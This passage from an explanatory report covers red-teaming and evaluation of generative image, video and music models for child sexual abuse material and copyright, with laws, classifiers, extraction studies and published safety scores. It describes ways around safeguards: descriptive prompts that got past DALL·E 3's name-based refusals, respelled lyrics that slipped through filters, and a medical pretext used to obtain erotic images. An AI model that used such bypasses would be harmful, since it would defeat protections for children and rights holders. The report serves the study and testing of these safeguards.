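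American law depends more on what the picture shows. The federal definition of child pornography (18 U.S.C. § 2256) covers images made using a real minor, computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real minor, and images altered to show an identifiable minor. Section 1466A covers obscene images of minors, including drawings and computer-generated images. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, a law firm's summary, explains that Congress added the obscenity requirement because the Supreme Court had in 2002 struck down an earlier ban on virtual child pornography. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concludes that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated material but not, for example, fake pornographic pictures of teenage girls.

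That exception is of little use to testers, because they can't know in advance what a model will generate. A request for an invented child might produce an image that resembles a real child, or that a court would find obscene.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes the result: developers can't identify when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix has worked.

### Lawful substitutes

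One substitute is to test whether a product recognises known abuse images when someone uploads them. A program reduces each upload to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of catalogued abuse material. OpenAI used Safer, a program from the child-safety organisation Thorn, to check uploads to Sora this way. The company rejected confirmed matches and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American charity. Testers can add the hashes of harmless photographs to a test list, then upload those photographs to see whether the system blocks them.

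Matching can't recognise a picture that nobody has catalogued, including any that a generator has just made. Sora therefore also used a Thorn classifier that looks for new material. Measuring its recall would require real abuse images, so a developer that can't lawfully hold them has to rely on someone else's measurements. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that large platforms in the UK will have to look for new material in publicly shared content from February 2027, if Parliament approves the rules.

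Developers can also use fingerprints to audit training data without anyone looking at the pictures. Thorn says two open datasets used to train image generators, LAION-5B and NudeNet, contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Developers can remove such images before training, but only if the images are already in a catalogue or a classifier recognises them. AISI lists reliable detection in training data as an unsolved problem. A model trained on clean data could still be unsafe, because image models can combine things they learned from separate pictures.

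Testers can check refusals without generating any images by disconnecting the image generator, sending written requests to the chat model or the input classifier, and recording only whether it refuses. They need to be careful with written replies, because in the UK it is a crime to possess advice on sexually abusing children. This method measures how many bad requests get through the first checks. It can't show what the image model would have drawn in response to those requests, or whether the output classifier would have caught it.

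It also misses sexual pictures that nobody asked for, which early versions of DALL·E 3 produced. Testers can look for these by repeating innocent requests for pictures of adults, but the same test with children could produce an illegal picture by accident.

OpenAI's published test results for Sora 2 have no category for child sexual abuse. For categories such as violence and adult nudity, the company ran adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, and measured how well the safeguards handled the resulting videos. It probably left out child sexual abuse because testing it in the same way would have meant making the material. OpenAI did use CSAM classifiers on Sora 2's output, and external testers examined the company's rules on youth safety, but it gave no score for either.

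### Sora's under-18 classifier

Developers can also test whether a program recognises children in ordinary, lawful pictures. For the first Sora, OpenAI built a classifier to detect people under 18 in images and mentions of minors in written requests. Sora refused to turn realistic uploaded pictures of children into videos, and it applied much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content when a written request involved a child.

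OpenAI tested the classifier on 4,974 images. It wanted the classifier to flag realistic children but not adults or fictitious children, because it allowed non-sexual cartoons and sketches of children. The last column of this table shows the accuracy recalculated from OpenAI's counts.

| Type of image | Images | Flagged as a child | Published accuracy | Recalculated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
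| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 99.28% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 97.37% | 99.27% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

OpenAI appears to have swapped the accuracy figures for the two adult groups, with a small rounding difference in one of them. As a result, the published figure implies that the classifier mistook about one realistic adult in 140 for a child, when it actually mistook about one in 38.

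The swap does not affect overall recall or precision. The classifier flagged 1,555 of the 1,589 images of realistic children, a recall of 97.86%, and missed 34, or about one in 47. It flagged 1,921 images in all, so its precision was 80.95%.

Of the 366 wrong flags, 323 were on images of fictitious children. Without that group, precision would have been 97.3%. The classifier was therefore much better at telling children from adults than at telling photographs from drawings. If a parent had tried to animate a picture-book illustration of a child, the classifier would have had nearly a one in three chance of flagging it. OpenAI called its approach cautious, and these errors are a modest drawback of catching more photographs of real children.

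OpenAI did not break down its results by age, so the 34 missed children could be mostly 17-year-olds or could include toddlers. It also gave no results by race, although it acknowledged that age-prediction programs may systematically underestimate the age of people from some racial groups. If so, Sora would wrongly reject adults from those groups more often.

It is even less certain that the classifier works as well on sexual images as on ordinary ones. It may recognise a child in a school photograph partly from the uniform or the classroom. OpenAI can't lawfully make the images needed to test this. Sora's other safeguards included human review and output classifiers that checked two frames per second of each video. OpenAI did not publish figures for how accurately these safeguards caught sexual content involving children.

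### Guidance for developers

OpenAI says it follows Thorn's recommendations when red-teaming for child safety, and that it stays within legal restrictions. Thorn advises companies with cloud-based products to watch for prompts that seek child sexual abuse material and to scan both uploads and outputs. Thorn also offers developers a red-teaming service with access to specialists. But if a developer relies on Thorn's recommendations, detection software and testers, the tests are a less independent check on its safeguards.

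AISI and Thorn have also written a safety protocol for developers and for platforms that host other people's models. It covers how developers can make models harder to misuse, and how platforms can control access and respond to abuse. AISI "encourages" organisations to adopt the protocol, but they can choose not to.

The Tech Coalition, an industry group, recommends in *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* that tests reflect how offenders behave while staying within the law. These aims conflict because a lawful tester has to stop before the model produces the picture that an offender would keep trying to get.

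The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, can tell developers what offenders are making. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material from January to October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, which is possible because each report is a web page that may contain many images. The number of items in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. The IWF has since said that it found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

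Such figures can help developers decide which risks to test first, but they are a poor measure of any one company's safeguards, because a count of images found online does not show which model produced them. The IWF's chief executive, Kerry Smith, has called for safety to be "baked into new technology by design" and welcomed the British government's plan to let approved organisations test models directly.

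### Britain's authorised testers

The government proposed that plan on 12 November 2025, as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed tests only to investigate programs suspected of being abuse-image generators. The new version would also allow tests of whether any technology, including a mainstream image model before release, could be used to create illegal material. It covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults as well as CSAM.

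The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government, and the sections on testing came into force on 29 June. Section 111 lets a minister create a legal defence through regulations, which need Parliament's approval, and then authorise particular people to use it. The government does not appear to have made these regulations yet. Until it does, and authorises someone to use the defence, a developer that generated CSAM in a test would have no more protection under this scheme than before the Act.

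The government has named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, and its memorandum says officials could also be authorised. AISI expects a "small number" of organisations. Ministers will be able to set conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Breaking a condition could be a crime punishable by a fine. AISI and the Home Office, the interior ministry, are consulting experts on how to prevent leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing. In the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the minister Lord Hanson promised "rigorous oversight" and mandatory safeguards.

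These conditions may be hard to meet in external red-teaming as OpenAI practises it, with individual testers in many countries. The regulations will need to specify whether a developer's authorisation can cover those testers. A British authorisation also wouldn't protect a tester in California from American law.

Critics objected that the government was allowing companies to test without requiring it. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that the children's charity NSPCC wanted mandatory testing. Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* reports that Baroness Kidron called the measure "permission, not obligation" in the House of Lords. She proposed Amendment 209, which would have required providers to assess the risk that their services could create CSAM and to reduce any risk they found within 14 days. The text in the UK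 Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* would also have given companies covered by the Online Safety Act two working days to report the risk to Ofcom, the communications regulator. A supporter argued in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) that voluntary commitments and enforcement after the fact were not enough.

The Act does not include Kidron's duty. The objection is strong, since the companies least interested in safety are also the least likely to apply for permission to test. A duty to assess risk would not have required every company to generate illegal pictures, because many could have used the lawful substitutes. But neither a duty nor a defence would do much about models that people download and alter on their own computers. AISI gives this as a reason why testing before release can't fully prevent misuse.

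### American proposals

Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a Stanford University proposal for a federal "safe harbor" that would let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argues that products used by tens of millions of people should be as safe as possible. According to Newser, she called for immediate congressional hearings after the scandal over Grok's sexualised pictures. She compared the situation to that of cybersecurity researchers, whom the Justice Department moved to protect in 2022.

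Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI has much interest in making Grok safer. As in Britain, legal protection would help only companies willing to test. It would also do little about open-source models, which Tech Policy Press says produce many of the abuse images.

Congress would also have to decide how to tell a tester from an offender who claims to be one. Approving testers in advance, as Britain plans to do, makes that easier but excludes anyone the government has not approved. Protecting anyone who acts in good faith would let more independent researchers take part, but prosecutors would have to judge people's motives after the images had been made.

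## Testing for copyright infringement

Testers can usually generate a suspected copy of a cartoon or a song and study it, which they can't do with child sexual abuse material. But they have difficulty working out what, if anything, the model has copied. Suppose someone asks for a cheerful mouse in white gloves and the result looks like a famous cartoon. The model may have reproduced a particular drawing from its training data, put the studio's character in a scene the studio never made, or borrowed only the look of 1930s animation, which nobody owns.

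Testers look for copied training examples by comparing the output with individual pictures or recordings. This comparison would miss a new picture of Batman eating noodles, so for characters they ask whether the figure is recognisable, whatever its pose or surroundings. Imitation of a living artist is harder to identify because testers have to compare the output with the artist's whole body of work.

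### Why similarity does not settle infringement

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) sets out what a claim of infringement requires in the United States. The material must be original expression, not a fact or an idea. The copier must have had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to its protected parts. The use must not fall under an exception, such as fair use for parody or research. A tester can measure similarity, and can sometimes show access if the training data is known, but the rest is a legal judgement.

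How similar an image must be to a work to infringe its copyright depends on the work. A standard product photograph of a bottle has "thin" protection, so a near-exact copy may infringe but a new photograph of the same bottle does not. A well-developed fictional character has "thick" protection, which can extend to new poses and new stories. A picture of a character could therefore infringe even if it scores lower for similarity to any one original than a non-infringing picture of a bottle.

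Haviv and colleagues argue that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Researchers have shown that models memorise things copyright probably doesn't protect, such as the generic mannequin on which online shops display T-shirts. Models can also draw Super Mario in ways that match no known training picture, and those drawings may infringe.

*AMCR* (2025) uses a simpler method, which compares a generated picture with a protected one and declares infringement if the similarity score passes a threshold. This could help a rights holder sort through suspicious pictures, but a parody and a pirated poster could get the same score. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with text under EU law, has a model compare characters' traits, development and backgrounds separately to tell a stock figure from a specific invention. This is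 closer to how a court reasons, but the result is still only evidence.

Haviv and colleagues want researchers to report how much they already knew about a work when they extracted it, whether the similarity persists across different prompts, and whether a similar output could arise without access to the original. Red-teamers could add all of this to their reports with little extra work, and readers could then distinguish a tester who typed a photograph's exact caption from one who asked for "a woman at a desk".

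### Searching for copied training images

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known test for memorised pictures, which is to run the same prompt many times and compare the results. Diffusion models, such as DALL·E 3, start from random noise, so the same prompt normally gives a different picture each time. If many of the results are nearly identical, the model has probably memorised a picture from its training data.

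The researchers tested Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on 160 million images. They chose the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates, used their captions as prompts and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were almost the same, they treated the group as a suspected copy. They then compared the suspects with the training images, using this measure of distance:

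distance = √( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

a and b are the two pictures' pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. The distance is 0 if the pictures are identical and 0.1 if every value differs by 0.1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The researchers counted two pictures as copies if the distance between them was 0.15 or less.

The researchers found 94 copies using a formula, and 13 more that it had missed by looking through the 1,000 most suspicious pictures themselves. (The paper gives the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107.) That is about one copy for every 3,300 prompts. This rate is a poor guide to what ordinary users would get, because the researchers picked the images most likely to be memorised, used their exact captions as prompts and ran each prompt 500 times. However, their definition of a copy was strict. They did not count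 a perfectly recognisable portrait of Barack Obama, because it was not close to any single training photograph.

More than a third of the extracted images carried an explicit notice restricting their use. Most of the others had no notice of their own, but the websites they came from may have claimed copyright.

The same procedure extracted 23 images from 1,000 prompts on Imagen, a Google model. The researchers concluded that Imagen memorised more than Stable Diffusion, but the two rates are hard to compare because they tested Imagen only on the 1,000 most duplicated prompts. A test of unusual images is better evidence for their conclusion. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, each of which appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

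A fixed threshold can also produce mostly false matches. When the researchers tried a limit of 0.05 on small models trained on tiny pictures, nearly all the "copies" were blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble one another anyway. They then checked whether an output was unusually close to one training image compared with that image's 50 nearest neighbours. With this relative measure they found 1,280 copied images, 2.5% of the dataset.

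Removing duplicates before training is only a partial remedy. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted images with far less computation and found that newer systems still produced some, even after their makers had removed duplicates. One of the systems was Midjourney v4, a commercial image generator. Often the model kept most of a picture and varied one part, as if filling in a template. Comparing whole pictures can miss such copies, so Webster masked the part that varied.

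*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction methods needed resources such as known captions, access to the training data or several specially trained models. External red-teamers testing a closed product normally have none of these. They can still repeat a prompt many times, look for near-identical outputs and search the web for the source. Only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can search the whole training set.

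### Asking for characters by name and by description

In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested models on 50 popular characters from films, cartoons and games. They asked for each character separately by name, by a description of about 60 words, and by a few keywords. They then used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can analyse pictures, to check whether the character appeared, and it was right 82.5% of the time.

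On Playground v2.5, the main test model, prompts that named a character produced about 60% of the characters, and prompts that described one without naming it produced about 48%. Five keywords worked almost as well as a description, and twenty worked better, if the keywords often appeared alongside the character's name in a large public collection of image captions. For Mario, two generic words were enough. A user could therefore generate a protected character unintentionally. Some descriptions also got past the safeguards of DALL·E 3, which refused requests that used a character's name.

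The researchers then imitated the way DALL·E 3 rewrites requests. On Playground, this cut the number of characters it generated from about 30 to 14. Their example shows why some still appeared, since the rewritten request for Mario left out his name but kept the moustache, red cap and overalls. They got better results by adding a negative prompt, a list of things for the model to avoid, which contained the character's name and its most telling keywords.

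| Model | Characters detected, out of 50, when requested by name | With rewriting and a negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 30.3 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| PixArt-α | 24.7 | 4.7 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 33.7 | 2.0 |
| VideoFusion (video) | 28.3 | 11.3 |

The figures are averages over repeated runs. The pictures still mostly had the general features users would want, such as showing a plumber. But a system has to work out which character the user's request would produce before it can put that character's name in a negative prompt, and the main experiment assumed that it had. The combination was also much less effective on the one video model tested.

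Two years later, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, reported in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. In March 2026, they sent 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos to 14 image models. They work for Sony, which has an interest in the subject because it owns films and games, but they describe their method in detail.

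The three models that the researchers ran on their own computers refused no prompts. Among the commercial products, the refusal rate was about 1% for Stability AI's, 5% to 11% for Google's, 11% for OpenAI's DALL·E 3, 16% for OpenAI's GPT Image 1, 31% for Runway's, and 37% and 50% for Amazon's two. On average across all the models, about half of the prompts that named something produced a recognisable version of it, compared with 27% to 28% of those that only described it.

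The three strictest products refused nearly every request that named a character or celebrity, but only 1% to 2% of requests for logos. DALL·E 3, by contrast, refused requests for logos more often than any other kind. An average refusal rate would hide these differences, so testers should report each category separately.

The refusal rates are more reliable than the rates of recognisable content, because the products returned error codes when they refused. Hoag and colleagues relied on an automated grader to judge the pictures. On a test set of 14,809 images, its accuracy was 67.7% and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.3%. Those figures imply that it flagged about 86% of the images that contained the intended subject and about 48% of those that did not. Some of the images without the intended subject may have contained a different character or logo.

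If the grader had raised false alarms that often in the main test, it would have flagged at least 48% of the pictures made from descriptions. It flagged only about 30%, so its false-alarm rate must have been lower there. The researchers did not have people check those pictures, so we don't know how much lower. An earlier study, *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025), warns that such graders may rely on superficial resemblance. For example, a grader might identify any plumber in a red cap as Mario.

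### Comparing artists' styles

Programs can also score how closely a picture resembles an artist's work. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (2026) tests one widely applicable score on pictures from four recent image models. The score matched 88 of 95 generated pictures to the intended artist for four artists whose real works it could distinguish from other people's, but only 1 of 92 for four artists whose real works it could not.

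Testers should try a style score on an artist's real works before they use it on imitations. Even a correct match can mislead. For example, a high rank for Goya shows that a picture looks like an etching, a technique that thousands of artists have used. An illustrator who knows an artist's work may notice a characteristic way of drawing hands, but may also have a stake in the answer.

Testing whether a product follows a rule about artists' names is easier than testing whether its output infringes copyright. Testers can ask for work in the style of living, dead and invented artists, then describe a living artist's style without naming the artist. OpenAI kept a blocklist of living artists' names for DALL·E 3, but like its blocklist of public figures, it could not catch prompts that used a description instead of a name.

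### Music and video

A song can have two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. An audio fingerprint, a compact summary of how a recording sounds, can identify a copied recording even after compression, but it will usually miss a new singer performing the same tune. Testers therefore also need a program that compares melodies, or people who know a lot of songs.

Most developers of music models have relied on the first kind of comparison. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) reviews six checks for memorisation. Four used detectors that depend on the sound of the recording, one used human listeners, and one used a model built to recognise cover versions. Three of the six tested only whether a model continuing a song reproduced the rest of it, so they would have missed copying from any other song.

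*YuE* (2025) used the cover-version model to check its open music generator for copying. The developers gave the generator 30 seconds of a song and the original lyrics, conditions that encourage copying, and compared 1,200 results with 1,200 training examples. Even the most similar pairs scored well below known cover versions. The developers concluded that YuE recombines patterns creatively instead of memorising whole songs. That seems reasonable for whole songs, but a comparison designed for entire tracks may not detect a copied chorus. The developers also set no score at which a result would count as a copy.

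*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that few developers measure memorisation, although independent researchers have shown how to. In one study, comparing spectrograms, which chart a sound's frequencies over time, worked better than comparing more abstract summaries. Other researchers got past lyric filters by using words that sounded like the originals but were spelled differently. Text filters miss these substitutions, so testers also need to check the finished audio.

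With video, a user can supply the protected material, for example by uploading a still from an animated film and asking the model to make the characters dance. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) describes this route as relatively unexplored, even though animating a reference picture is a routine part of video production. Testers who use only text prompts would miss it. A copied character in an image-upload test is weak evidence of memorisation, because the model can copy the character from the upload without having seen it in training.

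### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted content, including audio. It also adapted some text filters to spoken conversations and built others to block any output that contained music. During the limited trial of ChatGPT's new voice mode, OpenAI told the model not to sing. This rule can be applied without identifying the song, but it also blocks harmless requests, such as a parent asking for a made-up lullaby, and it does not cover spoken lyrics. Testers can try humming, chanting and reading lyrics aloud to find out what the model treats as singing.

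DALL·E 3 rewrites branded objects in generic terms, but this has a similar limit. OpenAI warned that some everyday objects are so strongly associated with a brand that the model may draw the branded version anyway, and advised commercial users to check their pictures especially carefully. A tester could ask for an unbranded object, such as a running shoe, and look for a familiar logo.

When a user named a living artist, the first Sora rewrote the request instead of refusing it, and it also rewrote brand names. A tester therefore gets a video and has to compare it with the artist's work to know whether the rewrite removed the style or only the name. OpenAI also adapted a GPT model to spot third-party content using the prompt, any uploads and the output together, which could catch a film still uploaded with a harmless instruction. For Sora 2, OpenAI blocked attempts to make music that imitated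 living artists or existing works, and accepted takedown requests from creators. The declaration users made when uploading pictures of people also covered rights to the material, but even an honest user may not know who owns it.

OpenAI's policy on characters changed within days of Sora 2's launch on 30 September 2025. At first, studios and other rights holders had to object if they did not want their characters in users' videos. Videos of well-known cartoon characters soon filled the app. On 3 October, Sam Altman announced that rights holders would get more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in system for people's likenesses, and admitted that some unwanted videos would still get through.

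Whether a video of a copyrighted character counts as a failure can depend on the date of the test. Sora allowed videos of SpongeBob SquarePants on 1 October 2025, but the same video could have counted as a failure a few weeks later. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora, which would have made some of the videos that had counted as failures permissible again. Testers of such a system need an up-to-date list of which characters are available and for what uses, and should record the date with every result.

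Strict copyright filters can also block harmless work. *WeGenBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 returned images for 1,961 of 2,000 general test prompts, and attributes the 39 failures to safety filters and copyright restrictions. It does not separate the two causes, so copyright restrictions could account for failures on up to about 2% of the prompts.

### Why there is no copyright score

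OpenAI published test scores for GPT-4o, Sora, Sora 2 and Images 2.5, but none for copyright.

There are good reasons to be cautious about reporting a failure rate for infringement. Whether an output infringes is a legal question that such a rate can't settle, and graders make many mistakes even about whether a character is present. A new licence can also immediately change whether an output infringes. A company facing lawsuits has a further reason not to publish a number that its opponents could present as an admission, though OpenAI has not given this as its reason.

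OpenAI could report how often its own rules fail, without measuring infringement. For example, it could count how often a request for a living artist's style got through, or how often a brand name stayed in a prompt after rewriting. Hoag and colleagues published how often recognisable characters appeared, with a clear warning that the rates were not legal findings. OpenAI already scores other categories that depend on judgement, such as hateful images. Legal risk explains the lack of published figures better than difficulty of measurement does. Without those figures, customers can't tell whether copyright safeguards improve from one model to the next.

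### Prompt tests as evidence in court

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) says Getty accused the company of copying millions of its images without permission. Getty also used prompts to show that the model could produce Getty's watermark. According to Haviv and colleagues, these prompts imitated the exact grammar and structure of Getty's own captions, and the court recognised that such tests depend on what the tester already knows.

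Stability blocked the prompts that had produced the disputed pictures, and Getty dropped its copyright claim about outputs during the trial. In November 2025, the English High Court found limited trade mark infringement from watermarks that early versions of the model produced. The court rejected the argument that the model was itself an infringing copy, because the model did not store the pictures. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

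A German court reached nearly the opposite conclusion a week after the English ruling. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that simple prompts could make ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs. The Munich court held that the lyrics were present in the model and that this counted as copying. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the outputs. The ruling was not final when issued. Haviv and colleagues object to using extraction tests this way, arguing that extracting a text with effort and prior knowledge does not prove that the model contains a copy in the legal sense. Their objection is weaker when the prompt simply asks for a song's lyrics.

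The prompt also affects who is to blame. US courts have sometimes held that the person who operates a copying machine makes the copy, not the company that supplies the machine. A picture of Darth Vader may therefore be stronger evidence against a developer if the user asked only for a villain in space than if the user named the character.

The number of prompts tried could matter in the case that Disney and Universal brought against Midjourney in June 2025, which the court has since combined with a similar one from Warner Bros. The studios' examples include pictures of Darth Vader and Bart Simpson. Midjourney argues that training on protected images is fair use. Сизов (2026) reports in *Midjourney* that the company wants the studios to hand over every prompt they tried on its product and every result, not only the ones that produced alleged copies. From a tester's point of view the request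 is fair, because ten copies from ten prompts is a far higher rate of copying than ten from ten thousand, though even a rare copy can infringe.

A magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some information about their own use of AI. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that the judge found Midjourney's broader requests either were irrelevant or sought protected material prepared for a lawsuit. Midjourney has also tried to narrow the case by citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

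On 29 September 2026, the magistrate judge approved an agreement on Midjourney's training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the company must copy everything it used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. The studios may then be able to trace individual outputs to their sources, a test that outsiders can't normally run on a commercial model.

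## Turning testers' findings into repeatable measurements

When a tester gets a forbidden picture from a model, the developer learns that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens or whether the next version will still have it. Ahmad and colleagues point out that red-teaming takes a lot of time and money, which makes it important to turn the findings into automated tests that a developer can rerun cheaply.

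### From one conversation to a test

Suppose a tester gets an erotic picture by presenting the request as medical. The tester records the whole conversation and notes which model snapshot produced the picture. The developer's staff then check whether a rule covers it, which is easy if the product bans all erotic imagery. GPT-4o's unrequested imitation of its users' voices was harder to classify, because a rule against helping impostors would have fit it poorly. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI specified that the model should keep to its preset voice and built tests that detect any departure from it.

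Next, staff label what the system should do. Several responses to the disguised erotic request would be acceptable, including a refusal and a harmless anatomical diagram. A test that accepted only refusals would count the diagram as a failure. OpenAI says it bases its recent image tests less on which forbidden category a request matches and more on whether the outcome would be harmful.

A single conversation makes a poor test, because the developer could pass it by blocking that exact wording. A language model can write variants with other pretexts or in other languages. The test also needs genuine medical requests, labelled as acceptable, or it can't measure over-refusal. An automated grader then labels the outputs, and the developer runs the whole set on each new version.

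Long conversations are awkward to rerun on a new model because the tester wrote each message after the first in response to the old model's replies. If the new model replies differently, the tester's next message may make no sense, and the new model may pass only for that reason. A program can take the tester's place and adapt its messages to each reply, but then the two versions of the model no longer get exactly the same test.

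### DALL·E 3 and the 2025 image generator

Testers of DALL·E 3 found gaps in the safeguards against misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI built tests for some of these areas by having GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' own. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether ChatGPT refused each forbidden request or rewrote it enough to make it acceptable.

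That test takes little compute because it doesn't need any images. But it can't detect an innocent-looking prompt that leads to a forbidden image, which was one of the weaknesses testers had found. OpenAI therefore also tested the images DALL·E 3 produced.

For its 2025 image generator, OpenAI converted thousands of conversations from external testers into automated tests. It added thousands of conversations written by a model from the company's rules, and a set of prompts imitating ordinary use. The table shows the results with all safeguards on.

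| Source of the test | Unsafe output avoided | Acceptable requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| External testers' conversations | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Model-written conversations | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Prompts imitating ordinary use | 93.2% | 99.3% |

OpenAI said that the similarity between the first two rows gave it more confidence in the safeguards. However, the averages don't show that, for erotic content, the system failed on 2.1% of the human testers' examples but only 0.8% of the model-written ones. A developer that used only model-written tests would have overestimated its safeguards against erotic images.

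Surprisingly, the last row shows that prompts imitating ordinary use led to unsafe output more often than prompts from people trying to cause it. OpenAI does not say whether the 93.2% covers all of these prompts or only those that called for forbidden content. It probably covers only the latter, since a 6.8% failure rate across all ordinary requests would be very high. Either way, a score on red-team prompts is not a worst case. A vague request from an ordinary user may be harder for safeguards to recognise than a determined attack.

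### Sora 2's test with a model that does not refuse

To measure recall, a developer needs many violating outputs, which a well-trained model rarely produces. For Sora 2, OpenAI took thousands of adversarial prompts from red-teaming and sorted them by policy area and type of use. It ran them through a helpful-only model, which does not refuse, and graded the resulting videos. It then checked how many unsafe videos the production safeguards blocked and how many benign ones they let through.

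| Adult nudity and sexual content | Unsafe content blocked | Benign content allowed |
|---|---|---|
| With a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |

The safeguards missed 1.60% of unsafe sexual videos that used someone's likeness and 3.96% of those that did not. They also blocked fewer benign videos of real people, so a stricter threshold for real people probably doesn't explain the gap on its own. The additional classifiers for real people may explain it, or the test videos of real people may have been easier to judge. OpenAI did not publish the number of videos in each group, so we can't tell whether the gap could be due to chance. In the other four categories, which included violence and self-harm, the safeguards blocked between 95.10% and 99.70% of unsafe videos.

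These scores describe how well the safeguards handle videos from a model that does not refuse. The released model may fail on different requests, and its failures may be harder to catch. OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 show how large that effect can be.

### Why recall fell in Images 2.0's thinking mode

When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 in April 2026, the first run in thinking mode produced too few violating images to measure recall, so the company ran the same prompts again.

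| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe or blocked, out of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

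A short calculation shows why the share of safe outcomes is almost the same in both modes:

share missed = share of images that violate × (1 − recall)

In standard mode, this is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.87%. In thinking mode, it is 6.7% × 12.5%, or about 0.84%. Thinking mode's lower rate of violations almost exactly offsets its lower recall.

Thinking mode is trained to turn bad requests into safe ones, which probably also explains its lower recall. Suppose standard mode makes 100 violating images, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle. The checks catch all the obvious ones and 16 of the subtle ones, so recall is 96%. Now suppose thinking mode turns 75 of the obvious requests into harmless images but none of the subtle ones. The checks catch 21 of the 25 violating images that remain, so recall drops to 84%, even though the checks work as before and users still see four violating images.

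The drop in the prompt check's recall, from 77.2% to 47.8%, fits this explanation. The model probably already responds safely to the obvious requests that the prompt check catches most easily. Recall alone is therefore a poor way to compare two products, since OpenAI could raise thinking mode's recall by making the model worse at handling obvious requests. For the same reason, Sora 2's recall may be higher on videos from a model that does not refuse than on the released model's own failures.

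The share of safe outcomes, like the accuracy figures for the first Sora, does not measure over-refusal. OpenAI published over-refusal scores for its 2025 image generator and for Sora 2, but not for Images 2.0 or 2.5.

The score also depends on the test. In September 2026, OpenAI tested Images 2.0 again for comparison with Images 2.5. This time 1.64% of adversarial prompts led to a violating image that the safeguards missed, nearly twice the April figure for standard mode. OpenAI may have used harder prompts or a stricter grader, so the product had not necessarily become worse. Scores from two system cards are therefore hard to compare unless the developer ran both versions on the same test.

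### Four failures against one in Images 2.5

OpenAI ran Images 2.0 and 2.5 on the same test. It reports that 2.07% of sexual prompts led to an unsafe image reaching the user with Images 2.0, 1.04% with Flare and 0.52% with Sunburst. That looks like a fourfold improvement from Images 2.0 to Sunburst.

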